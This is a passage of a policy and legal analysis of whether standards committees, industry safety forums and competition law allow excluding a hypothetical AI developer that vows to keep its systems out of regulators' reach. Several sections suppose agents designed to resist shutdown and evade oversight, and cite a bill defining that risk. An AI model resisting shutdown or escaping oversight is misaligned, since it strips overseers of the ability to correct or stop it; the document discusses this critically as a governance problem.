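A large company can also take part through several countries at once. It can join the national standards body of each country where it has a branch, and may hire consultants elsewhere. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. A committee that refused the company in the opening case would also have to watch for its subsidiaries and consultants.

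ANSI's rules require an accredited organisation to disclose, on request, the name, affiliation and interest category of each voting member. If a member sits as an individual, the organisation must also name any sponsor that funds the work. Consultants typically fall under the interest category of whoever employs or sponsors them.

However, the one-third guideline might not have made JTC 21 very different, because ANSI's categories separate companies that produce AI from companies that use it. A committee could meet the guideline with a third of its seats held by AI developers and another third by banks and manufacturers that buy their systems, which would give industry two-thirds of the votes.

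### What standards bodies can punish

Standards bodies can discipline participants for how they behave after they join. In its code of conduct, ISO asks participants to put the benefit of the international community above the interests of any one organisation, and not to hinder the development of standards. Complaints usually go to the committee's leaders and to the national body that appointed the expert, which can withdraw the appointment. ISO can also remove experts from a working group if they never contribute, and reduce a national body to observer status if it keeps missing votes.

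The IEEE expects people in its standards work to follow its codes of ethics and conduct, and it can censure, suspend or expel members who break them. The ethics code commits them to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. That duty is broad enough to support an argument that an engineer breaches it by building a system designed to escape every regulator. But the complaint would be about the engineer's own work, and the chief executive's announcement would at most help to explain what that work was for.

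The IETF, the open internet standards body, can suspend people from its mailing lists for persistent disruption, and it has a separate procedure for harassment. Both procedures apply to individuals, whoever employs them.

None of these three bodies appears to treat a declared aim as an offence in itself. ISO's duty not to hinder standards comes closest to doing so, but a company that wants to escape all oversight could still comply by sending an engineer who answers every comment promptly and improves the draft.

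The announcement could still be evidence of intent. If an engineer files hundreds of trivial comments just before a deadline, the committee might assume the engineer is being thorough. It would have more reason to suspect obstruction if the engineer's employer had publicly promised to keep its models away from regulators. Even then, the committee would be punishing the obstruction, and it would need to show that the comments were trivial.

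Conduct codes can also protect a company from exposure. JTC 21's rules keep participants' identities confidential, so a civil society expert who warned the public that the company had joined might break the code, even though the company had not broken it.

### The opening case under ANSI's rules

Suppose an ANSI-accredited organisation runs the committee in the opening case, and the company applies for a vote. The company explains that the committee's tests would cover its models, which is enough to show a direct and material interest. The organisation must then decide which interest category the company belongs in.

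The committee should class the company as a producer. The company might prefer to count as a user, since it also buys other firms' models, or might sponsor an academic to sit under general interest. But ANSI reserves general interest for people who fit no other category, and expects members to be classified by the business interests behind them. The committee also may not invent a category to avoid the balance requirements, so it couldn't reclassify some of its existing producers to hide that they already hold too many seats.

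Some members then object to the application because the chief executive has promised to keep the company's systems out of regulators' reach, and because producers already hold eight of the 24 seats. The committee should consider these objections separately, because they would fare very differently on appeal.

ANSI's rules concern stakes, interests and procedure, so they give little support for excluding a company because it aims to evade oversight. An organisation that refused the company a vote because of that declared aim would have to defend the refusal as a reasonable restriction. Its defence would be stronger if it had adopted the restriction before the company applied and had applied it to everyone.

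The objection about balance is much stronger. The committee could let the company attend and comment, but ask it to wait for a vote until the committee had recruited two members from other categories. The committee must treat other producers the same way. If it admitted a friendlier AI laboratory the following month without recruiting anyone else, the company could fairly say that balance had been an excuse.

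The committee also has to keep its test questions away from developers. It could describe in the standard how to choose, store and replace the questions, and ask an independent laboratory to hold them. If no AI developer on the committee could see the questions, the company could not fairly complain of being singled out.

If the committee still refuses the company a vote solely because of its declared aim, the company would first appeal to the standards organisation, which must have an impartial procedure for hearing complaints about its actions. The company would have to show that the refusal had harmed it. The organisation may charge only a reasonable fee, fixed in advance, and the company can ask for a waiver.

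If that fails, the company can ask ANSI's Board of Standards Review to reconsider the approval of the finished standard, or challenge the organisation's accreditation before ANSI's Executive Standards Council. It can bring the accreditation challenge without waiting for the first appeal to end. On the present wording, the company would probably have the better case if it was refused only because of its declared aim, and the organisation would if it had refused the company under the balance rule and applied that rule evenly.

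If the company lost the vote, it could still comment on new projects, since anyone may do so within 30 days of an organisation announcing one. If a commenter claims that the proposed standard duplicates or conflicts with an existing or already announced American National Standard, the organisation must discuss the claim with the relevant interests within 90 days of the comment deadline. It can't submit the draft for public review until that discussion ends. The outcome is usually not binding, and an organisation that has tried in good faith to arrange the discussion can proceed after the 90 days. The company could therefore cause some delay, but it could not stop the project.

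The company can also object during public review. The organisation must then try to resolve the objection and explain in writing what it has done. If the objection remains unresolved, the organisation must report it to the voting members, who may change their votes. Even after publication, an interested party harmed by the standard can ask for its withdrawal. So under ANSI's rules the committee may be able to deny the company a vote, but the organisation must still consider the company's objections.

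Some organisations vote by canvass, sending the draft to a list of interested parties instead of convening a committee. The Information Technology Laboratory at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this method. Under NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), ANSI's requirements are the controlling document on procedure and policy. The company would apply to join the list, and a refusal would raise the same questions about interest, balance and appeal.

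### The same company at ISO and the IETF

At ISO, the company would need to have its engineer appointed through a national standards body. In the United States, it would approach the ANSI-accredited advisory group that prepares the American position. Other national bodies have their own admission rules, so the company might be admitted in one country and refused in another.

If one country's standards body refused the company, the company could try again in any other country where it had a branch. The international committee could complain about the engineer's behaviour after the appointment, but it would have little say over who was appointed. To exclude the company completely, many national bodies would each have to refuse it and justify doing so. A national government keen to promote the company might also press its standards body to appoint the engineer.

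Voting by country limits the harm a hostile company can do through ISO's formal ballots, but it does less to limit the influence of an engineer who volunteers to write the first draft.

At the IETF, the engineer would join a mailing list, and nobody would assess the company's interest, assign it a category or reserve a place for someone else. Participants speak as individuals, and a working group's chairs judge whether the group has reached rough consensus. One person's technical objection can carry weight, but the group can proceed once it has properly considered the objection and found it unconvincing.

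The chief executive's announcement would therefore have no procedural effect at the IETF. Other participants could consider it when deciding how carefully to check the engineer's proposals. If the engineer disrupted the discussion, the IETF could suspend them from the mailing list, and the company could have a colleague join instead.

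## How safety forums choose their members

Unlike an ANSI-accredited committee, a private safety forum doesn't owe applicants a hearing. Its founders decide whom to invite, and a company they leave out has no grounds for complaint unless a specific law provides them.

ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (June 2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to join a new project on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. INCITS, an ANSI-accredited organisation, runs the project. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum publicly supported it. The Forum works on much the same risks, including biological threats and cyberattacks, but admits only companies that meet its criteria. If the company in the opening case approached both, INCITS would have to apply ANSI's rules on interest and balance, while the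 Forum could simply turn it down.

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance lacks the legal weight of a formal standard, so the Forum has less reason to promise openness. It also handles secrets. According to its *FMF Information Sharing*, members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate those models, and "capabilities of concern", which include model autonomy. A company that wants to build agents nobody can switch off might use a warning about autonomy to help design them, so the other members have a reason to want control over who joins.

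### Freedom of association

The political theorist Stuart White's 1997 article *Freedom of Association and the Right to Exclude* defends the freedom to choose members. It argues that an association belongs to its members and serves their purposes because they can keep other people out. For example, a chess club that had to admit anyone who preferred football would soon stop being a chess club.

White did not think the right was unlimited, because exclusion can also harm the interests of the people left outside. How much it harms them depends largely on whether they have somewhere else to go. A developer the Forum refused could still look for other partners, such as the Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance. Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Becomes The Newest Member Of Nvidia-Led Open Secure AI* reported that the alliance had grown from 40 members to more than 120. But if the Forum were the only place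 to learn of a serious attack in time to stop it, the refusal would be much harder to defend.

American law also protects the freedom to exclude, within limits. In *Roberts v. United States Jaycees*, the Supreme Court let Minnesota require a civic organisation for young men to admit women as full members. The Jaycees had given women what amounts to a restricted seat, letting them join as associates but not vote or hold office. The Court thought the organisation was too large and unselective to resemble a family or a circle of friends. It also saw no good evidence that full membership for women would stop the Jaycees from expressing their views.

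In a later case, *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale*, the Court let the Scouts dismiss an assistant scoutmaster for being openly gay, despite a New Jersey law against discrimination. The majority accepted that keeping him would interfere with the Scouts' message, and largely took the organisation's word for what that message was. The dissenting justices doubted that the Scouts had a settled message about homosexuality. A forum that hopes to rely on *Dale* would therefore be wise to write down, before anyone applies, that its members accept outside oversight.

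In both cases a statute required the group to admit someone. No comparable statute seems to protect AI developers that reject oversight, so a forum would not need a constitutional defence to refuse one unless a legislature passed such a law. The First Amendment also gives a rejected developer no right to join, because it restrains governments rather than private organisations.

If a legislature passed such a law, the forum's defence would depend partly on what the forum does. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result in *Jaycees* but wrote separately that a mainly commercial association has much less constitutional protection in choosing its members than an association formed to express opinions. The Frontier Model Forum has features of both. It publishes views on how to develop AI safely, and admitting a company that had promised to escape regulators could undermine those views.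 It also gives paying companies information that helps them protect their products, which looks more like a trade service.

### What the Frontier Model Forum requires

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Forum in 2023. By June 2025 Amazon and Meta had joined them, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, which also sets out the criteria:

| Criterion | What a member must do | What it tests |
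|---|---|---|
| Capability | Show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale | Practice |
| Acknowledgement | State publicly that frontier models pose public safety and societal risks | Declared position |
| Guidelines | Publish how it evaluates and reduces those risks | Practice |
| Safety review | Show that it has reviews that may delay or suspend deployment | Practice |
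| Outside research | Show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations | Practice |
| Contribution | Commit to taking part, and to paying, for at least three years | Promised practice |

The capability test uses a moving threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* (September 2026 version) defines a frontier model for membership purposes as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. If the company in the opening case applied in December 2026, its best model would have to outperform every model in wide use since December 2025 or earlier, but it could trail the newest models by several months.

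The Frontier Model Forum says it chose a broad definition of frontier models so that more companies could contribute. Its founders started with a narrower one. Google's 2023 announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, described frontier models as large-scale models that exceed existing capabilities, which taken literally would cover very few models at any one time.

Even the broader definition excludes most developers, however careful they are. It would probably exclude Conway Research, whose Automaton project came closest to openly seeking to evade oversight, unless Conway could show that it had the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum could exclude Conway for lacking those resources without deciding what it meant by "sovereign", so small projects of this kind are much more of a problem for open standards committees than for the Forum.

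The acknowledgement is the only criterion about a company's stated beliefs. A laboratory that dismissed the risk of catastrophe as science fiction would fail it, even if the laboratory let regulators inspect everything it built. The company in the opening case could easily pass if its chief executive said that frontier models are extremely dangerous, even if he or she gave that danger as the reason no government should control them.

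The Forum already judges companies by their declared position on risk, though not on oversight. This is sensible, since a company that sees no danger has little to contribute to a discussion of how to reduce it. The test is also easy to pass, because a company that privately thought the risks were nonsense could publish the required sentence without losing anything.

The other criteria are harder to fake because they require documents, procedures or money. A member must publish its guidelines, so outsiders can compare them with what it later does. Its safety reviews must cover a model's whole lifecycle and be able to delay or suspend deployment. Meta's postponement of its Muse agent would be good evidence of such a process, though a member need not have stopped a release before. But these are internal controls, so a company could run very strict reviews and still refuse to let any regulator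 check them.

Support for third-party evaluation comes closest to requiring members to accept oversight. It falls short because oversight includes some power to demand change, which an evaluator may not have. The wording is also loose enough that a company might meet the criterion by funding outside research and hiring an evaluator whose access it controls. To rule out evasion, the Forum could require each member to let its models be tested by an evaluator it does not control, and to act on serious findings or explain publicly why it had not.

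The three-year commitment discourages companies from joining for a few months to collect warnings and then leaving, but it does little to stop a rich company with bad intentions. It may also make expulsion awkward, since members' fees fund the Forum and losing one large contributor could strain its budget.

The company in the opening case could therefore meet every specific criterion. The Forum could still refuse it, because *Membership* also describes the companies the Forum seeks as having "a proven commitment to AI safety and security". That phrase is broad enough to cover an objection to the chief executive's announcement, or to a competitor that the members merely dislike.

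Representatives of the member companies sit on the board that oversees the Frontier Model Forum, so an applicant's rivals probably make the final decision on whether to admit it. The published criteria don't provide for an appeal or explain what happens to a member that stops meeting them. A September 2024 version of the Forum's *Our mission* said that a global board, including people from academia and civil society, would advise it. The 2026 version no longer mentions that board. Outside advisers might have noticed if the companies applied the criteria unevenly, though they could not have overruled the companies.

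Meta's membership shows that the criteria have little to do with attitudes to regulation. Meta was on the Forum's list of members in June 2025, a month before it refused to sign the EU code of practice. Neither that refusal nor Zuckerberg's later objection to industry-wide coordination conflicts with any of the criteria, because a member can call a regulator's code unworkable and still publish guidelines, delay dangerous models and pay its fees.

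### Joining by contribution or by signature

Governments have set up groups that are easier to enter. NIST, the US standards institute, created a consortium to develop methods for measuring the safety of AI systems, and the Forum was a founding member, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*. NIST asked applicants what they could contribute, such as expertise, data or models, and had participants sign a research agreement, but it did not ask them to declare a view about the dangers of AI. A developer outside the Forum could therefore work in the consortium alongside the Forum's staff.

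NIST would also have less freedom than the Forum to reject a company for its opinions, because the First Amendment restricts the government's choice of members, whereas it protects a private group's choice from government interference. If NIST refused a company because the company's chief executive had criticised regulation, the company could argue that a public body had punished it for its speech. NIST would have a stronger defence if it required every participant to follow the same rules on testing and confidentiality, and refused a company only for not agreeing to them.

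A developer joins the signatories to the EU code of practice by signing all or part of it; xAI signed only part. It doesn't need its competitors' approval, and it doesn't have to like the code, but it must carry out the commitments it accepts, and the European Commission can enforce the underlying law. If the company in the opening case signed, its signature would be hard to reconcile with the chief executive's announcement. The Commission could reasonably ask which one the company meant, but it would learn more by checking whether the company kept its commitments.

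The Paris call for AI safety and security works in a similar way. In November 2026, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* listed six governments and ten AI companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Google and Meta had not signed, and the declaration remained open to others. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when they go wrong. A firm that sells agents designed to resist any shutdown could not keep the shutdown promise, so the call could exclude it regardless of its aims. This works only if someone checks that signatories keep their promises, and BetaKit reports that it is unclear how the commitments will be enforced.

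### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would do more than the Forum does. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. There is no reliable report that it has launched.

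Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned standards authority on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. They first wanted federal oversight too, but Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, links the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

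The Authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also accredit independent auditors and work out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. The planners have not settled whether the Authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some planners doubt it has the resources to keep up. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, Anthropic also proposed a limited government waiver from antitrust law for cooperation on safety, which OpenAI's Chris Lehane considered unnecessary.

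Brokerage firms generally have to join FINRA, but nobody would have to join the Authority, and no regulator would supervise it under the current plan. The companies have not said how it would enforce its rules or decided who may become a member.

The scope of the Authority's testing is separate from its membership. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, but this does not mean that the Authority would refuse them membership. The Authority would set benchmarks to decide which models needed evaluation, and Meta's models could come under its standards later if they became capable enough. Meta might then face tests that its competitors had written without it. Or it might join early and help write tests that did not yet apply to its own models.

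Some in the industry worry that the Authority will become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was over who writes them, "who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that his support for guardrails was sincere. A company can accept demanding safety commitments and still object to three rivals deciding how everyone should measure them.

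Refusing the company in the opening case could also backfire, because it could go on selling its models with one fewer group testing them. The Authority could avoid this by separating testing from membership. It could offer to test any developer's models and publish the results, but give votes on the tests only to companies that had agreed to be bound by them. If the company declined the tests, its customers would at least know that it had.

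## What competition law allows when rivals exclude a rival

Rival laboratories that turned away the company in the opening case might gain some of its customers, whereas a regulator would not. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic vote to keep a fourth developer out of their planned Standards Authority, competition law treats the vote as an agreement among competitors, even if they sincerely fear that developer's plans. The excluded developer can sue them, and in the United States a plaintiff who wins antitrust damages normally recovers three times its losses.

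The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not cover the federal government's own decisions, and states may replace competition with regulation. Antitrust law therefore seldom constrains a regulator that excludes a developer, though the regulator must still follow the statute it works under and respect the developer's constitutional rights.

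Private bodies can't easily claim this immunity. North Carolina's dental board had driven non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening business. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied it immunity, even though it was a state agency, because practising dentists controlled it and the state did not actively supervise them. Informal encouragement from officials is an even weaker defence. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise prices and gone along with it, but they lost because Congress had not authorised the scheme. The planned Authority's founders would therefore have a poor defence if they excluded a rival and argued that the White House had told them to agree on standards among themselves.

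### Two ways to judge an agreement

Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain kinds of agreement without examining their effect on the market. The law firm Holland & Knight lists agreements to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids and restrict output as falling under this rule. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors fixed a price, the competitors cannot argue that the price was fair.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition in some market, not just that the plaintiff lost business. The defendants can reply that the agreement also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then argue that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition. Plaintiffs rarely win these cases, so the court's choice of rule matters a great deal.

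A group boycott is an agreement among competitors to deny a rival something it needs to compete. The Supreme Court once treated group boycotts as illegal per se almost without exception, but it has since narrowed the rule.

Even under the rule of reason, a safety body can't defend an exclusion simply by arguing that it makes the world safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and judges could not reopen the question industry by industry. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey on cooperation over AI safety, one antitrust expert cited this case as a reason why courts and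 agencies may not offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefit.

A forum would do better to argue that the exclusion improves its members' products. If laboratories expect one member to misuse their warnings, they will share fewer of them, and every member's models will be easier to attack. More secure models benefit customers, and benefits of that kind count under the rule of reason. The forum would need evidence that members had withheld warnings because of that member, or probably would.

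### The American cases

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a small manufacturer sued after the American Gas Association twice refused to give its gas burner a seal of approval. The association's members included gas utilities and rival manufacturers. Radiant Burners alleged that the tests were arbitrary, that its competitors influenced them, and that the utilities would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The lower courts dismissed the case because the loss of one manufacturer did not seem to hurt the public. The Supreme Court reinstated it and treated the alleged refusal to supply gas as illegal per se.

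The case established that a safety seal can be part of a boycott if the firms behind it also control something the rival needs, though the Court never decided whether the burner was safe or the allegations were true. If the large cloud companies sat on a safety body and agreed not to rent machines to developers without its certificate, a developer denied one would have a very similar complaint to Radiant Burners', with computing power in place of gas.

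In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer who was not a member but relied on those lines. It gave him no warning and then would not tell him why. A collective refusal like this would ordinarily have been illegal per se. The exchange pointed out that federal securities law required it to police its members. The US Supreme Court accepted that this duty could excuse some exclusions, but not one carried out without notice, reasons or a chance to reply.

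The Court extended liability to the standards body in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). Hydrolevel sold a safety device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at the leading manufacturer of such devices was also vice-chairman of the society's boiler subcommittee. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped arrange an inquiry to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then drafted a reply that cast doubt on them. The society sent it on its letterhead, and the manufacturer's salesmen showed it to customers.

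The society was liable even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, because customers reasonably believed that the volunteers spoke for it. A safety body would run the same risk if one laboratory's employee, while chairing one of the body's working groups, wrote to hospitals that a rival's models failed a standard.

The Court narrowed the per se rule for expulsions in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About a hundred office-supply shops owned a cooperative that bought goods wholesale. The cooperative expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without notice, an explanation or a hearing. Pacific relied on *Silver*, but the Court held that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal. The stock exchange in *Silver* had needed a fair procedure because it was using a statute to excuse conduct that would otherwise have been illegal.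 The cooperative needed no such excuse unless the expulsion was itself an unreasonable restraint.

The per se rule applied only if Pacific showed that the cooperative had market power or "exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition"; otherwise the rule of reason applied. Most shops could presumably buy pens elsewhere, and a cooperative has good reasons to choose its members. This test is the most useful one for AI forums because it focuses on what an excluded developer loses. A developer can probably manage without a monthly meeting but not without a certificate that all its customers demand.

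*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows that competitors can break the law while obeying a standards body's rules. The National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, in its model electrical code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting. The recruits sat together and took instructions by walkie-talkie and hand signals. Members at the meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390.

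Many state and local governments adopted the code as law, so Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, claimed the protection that antitrust law gives to lobbying. The Court rejected the claim because the association was a private body whose voters included people with money at stake. Rival laboratories may therefore ask Congress to bar a developer from the market, even for selfish reasons, but they have much less protection if they pack a private committee and bar the developer themselves. The Court looked more favourably on private standards based on objective expert judgement and set through procedures that keep members with a financial stake from biasing the result.

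### The 2004 Act

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 might have given the gas association and the engineering society less reason to worry about lawsuits, provided they qualified for it. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying body's standards work, including its use of a standard to assess products. If the body also notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work, a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of triple that amount.

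To qualify for protection, a body needs the five attributes in Circular A-119, which include openness and an appeals process. An ANSI-accredited committee should meet this test. The Frontier Model Forum probably would not, because it admits only companies that satisfy its criteria and has published no appeals process. A body that excluded a developer unfairly might also weaken its claim to be open, and so risk losing that protection when it needed it.

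The Act does not extend this protection to the companies on the committee. If rival laboratories organised a vote like the one against plastic conduit, the standards body might face a limited claim while the laboratories faced the full one. The Act also does not cover agreements to fix prices or divide markets. Holland & Knight therefore describe the existing statutory protections as partial.

### The European position

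EU law bans agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines explain how the Commission applies this ban to cooperation between competitors. An agreement on a standard will normally be lawful if anyone may take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and companies can access the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

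A body that restricts participation loses this assurance, but it has not necessarily broken the law. The Commission then looks at the likely effects on the market, taking into account whether competing standards exist. Under the guidelines, a body can also reduce the harm by keeping outsiders informed and consulting them as the work goes on. Giving a developer a seat with limited rights would therefore be easier to defend than excluding it.

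The Court of Justice dealt with exclusion more directly in two sports cases on 21 December 2023. The International Skating Union ran its own competitions and decided whether anyone else could hold one. Skaters who entered an unauthorised event risked long bans, which at one time included lifetime bans. In the *Superleague* case, FIFA and UEFA had similar powers over new football competitions and had threatened clubs and players who joined a breakaway league.

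The Court did not object in principle to organisations deciding whether to approve their competitors' events. But because they had an obvious interest in refusing, they needed criteria and procedures that were transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. Without these, the rules restricted competition by their very object, so the authorities didn't have to prove their effects. The Court also held that organisations can't justify such a restriction merely by showing that it serves a legitimate public-interest aim. They have to meet a stricter test, which includes proving that the restriction produces real efficiencies and that consumers get a fair share of them.

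A safety body run by AI laboratories could have the same conflict of interest as the skating union if developers needed its approval to sell their models. The phrase "a proven commitment to AI safety and security" in the Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria would probably be too vague for a body with that power. The comparison is weaker for the Forum today, because a laboratory outside it can still sell its models, whereas a skater banned by the union had almost nowhere else to compete.

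### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

The debate over antitrust protection for AI companies intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing AI development. He suggested that companies in democratic countries might agree on safety checkpoints and limits on the computing power used for training. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court might see such an agreement as a restriction on output, which can be illegal per se. Amodei anticipated this problem and wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express.

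OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. He and Amodei may disagree less than it seems, because Amodei wanted both to warn competitors about attacks, which is fairly safe under existing law, and to agree with them to delay models, which is not. It is somewhat unclear, though, how narrow the industry's request was. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown.

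Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His concern applies strongly to exclusion, because a company that helps write a costly rule and also controls who gets a certificate under it can both raise a smaller rival's costs and deny it the certificate.

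The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, but said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq reports that the department was considering new guidance. The department could also use its business-review process, which lets companies describe a plan and find out whether the department currently intends to challenge it.

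Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement on cybersecurity in which the department and the FTC said companies were unlikely to have antitrust trouble if they shared technical information about threats, such as the signature of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's members do something similar when they warn one another about weaknesses in their models. Companies that want to discuss when to release a model or how fast to develop the next one can take much less reassurance from the statement.

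Aidan Gomez of Cohere argued that the rules for such an important technology could not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so it has its own reasons to oppose them. But in antitrust cases the excluded firm is usually a competitor, and it is often the only party with enough at stake to complain.

Several specialists also doubted that the companies needed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise finds that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed an exemption but saw some value in guidance. One warned of a "long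 history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

The best argument on the other side is that companies may avoid useful cooperation because their lawyers can't be sure it is legal, even when it is. An article in Just Security makes this case, and adds that competition to release better models leaves each company less time to build safeguards. Guidance would only partly solve this, because it describes what the agencies plan to do and courts need not follow it in private lawsuits. An excluded developer could therefore sue even if the Justice Department had decided not to.

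### The Banks–Schiff bill

Two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, had already proposed a statutory exemption before Amodei made his request. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate on 23 July, would protect companies that share information or assistance about defined AI security risks, or that agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce those risks. Before carrying out such an agreement, companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.

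One risk the bill defines is that an AI system could substantially reduce the ability of its developer, an auditor or a government authority to oversee it, control it or shut it down. An agent that nobody can switch off fits this description well, so under the bill the other laboratories could warn one another about the company's agents and work together to defend against them.

It is less clear whether they could also exclude the company. According to a 2026 press release from Senator Jim Banks' office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies Combat*, the bill explicitly prohibits boycotts. The bill's text does prohibit them under its provision on sharing information, but it has no such prohibition for agreements to limit the release or use of AI.

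This gap probably would not help a forum that only refused the company a seat, because the refusal would not limit the release or use of any AI system. It might help laboratories that agreed to stop the company's agents from running on their models, because they could describe the agreement as limiting the "use" of AI. The excluded company would call it a boycott.

The laboratories would still have to show in court that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose had played at most an insubstantial part. That would be difficult if their emails also discussed winning the company's customers. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction by showing that the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. The company could sue over anything the exemption did not cover, but it might struggle to learn what its rivals had told the Justice Department, because the bill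 would keep their notice from the public.

The bill would also give a forum one fairly neutral condition for membership. It would protect a company that receives information only if the company uses it for security and has reasonable internal controls against other uses. A forum could require every applicant to show that it had such controls. The company in the opening case would not meet this condition if it wanted the warnings to help it build agents that resist shutdown. Nor would a conventional laboratory that passed the warnings to its sales team.

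The bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee as S. 5105, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*, and House sponsors introduced a companion bill, H.R. 9914, the same day. Supporters also tried to add similar language to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Representative Bob Latta drafted one version in June (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year.

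There is no reliable report that the exemption will be in the final version. Lawmakers were still negotiating what to add to the defence bill at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Schiff's party will then control both chambers, so he may have a better chance if he reintroduces the exemption.

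### The same developer, excluded twice

A single developer's case best shows the difference between being excluded from meetings and being excluded from a market. Suppose ten laboratories run a discussion group that meets monthly to compare safety practices and publishes its general conclusions. The company in the opening case applies to join, and the members refuse because its chief executive has promised to keep its systems out of regulators' reach.

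The refusal is an agreement among competitors, so American antitrust law applies. The ten laboratories may well dominate the market for advanced models, but the group sells nothing and controls nothing the company needs to sell its own models. A court would therefore probably use the rule of reason, which would require the company to show that its absence from the meetings led to higher prices, worse products or less choice for customers. That would be very difficult. The members could reply that they speak more freely when the company is absent. European law would probably lead to the same result, because the refusal would have little effect on the market.

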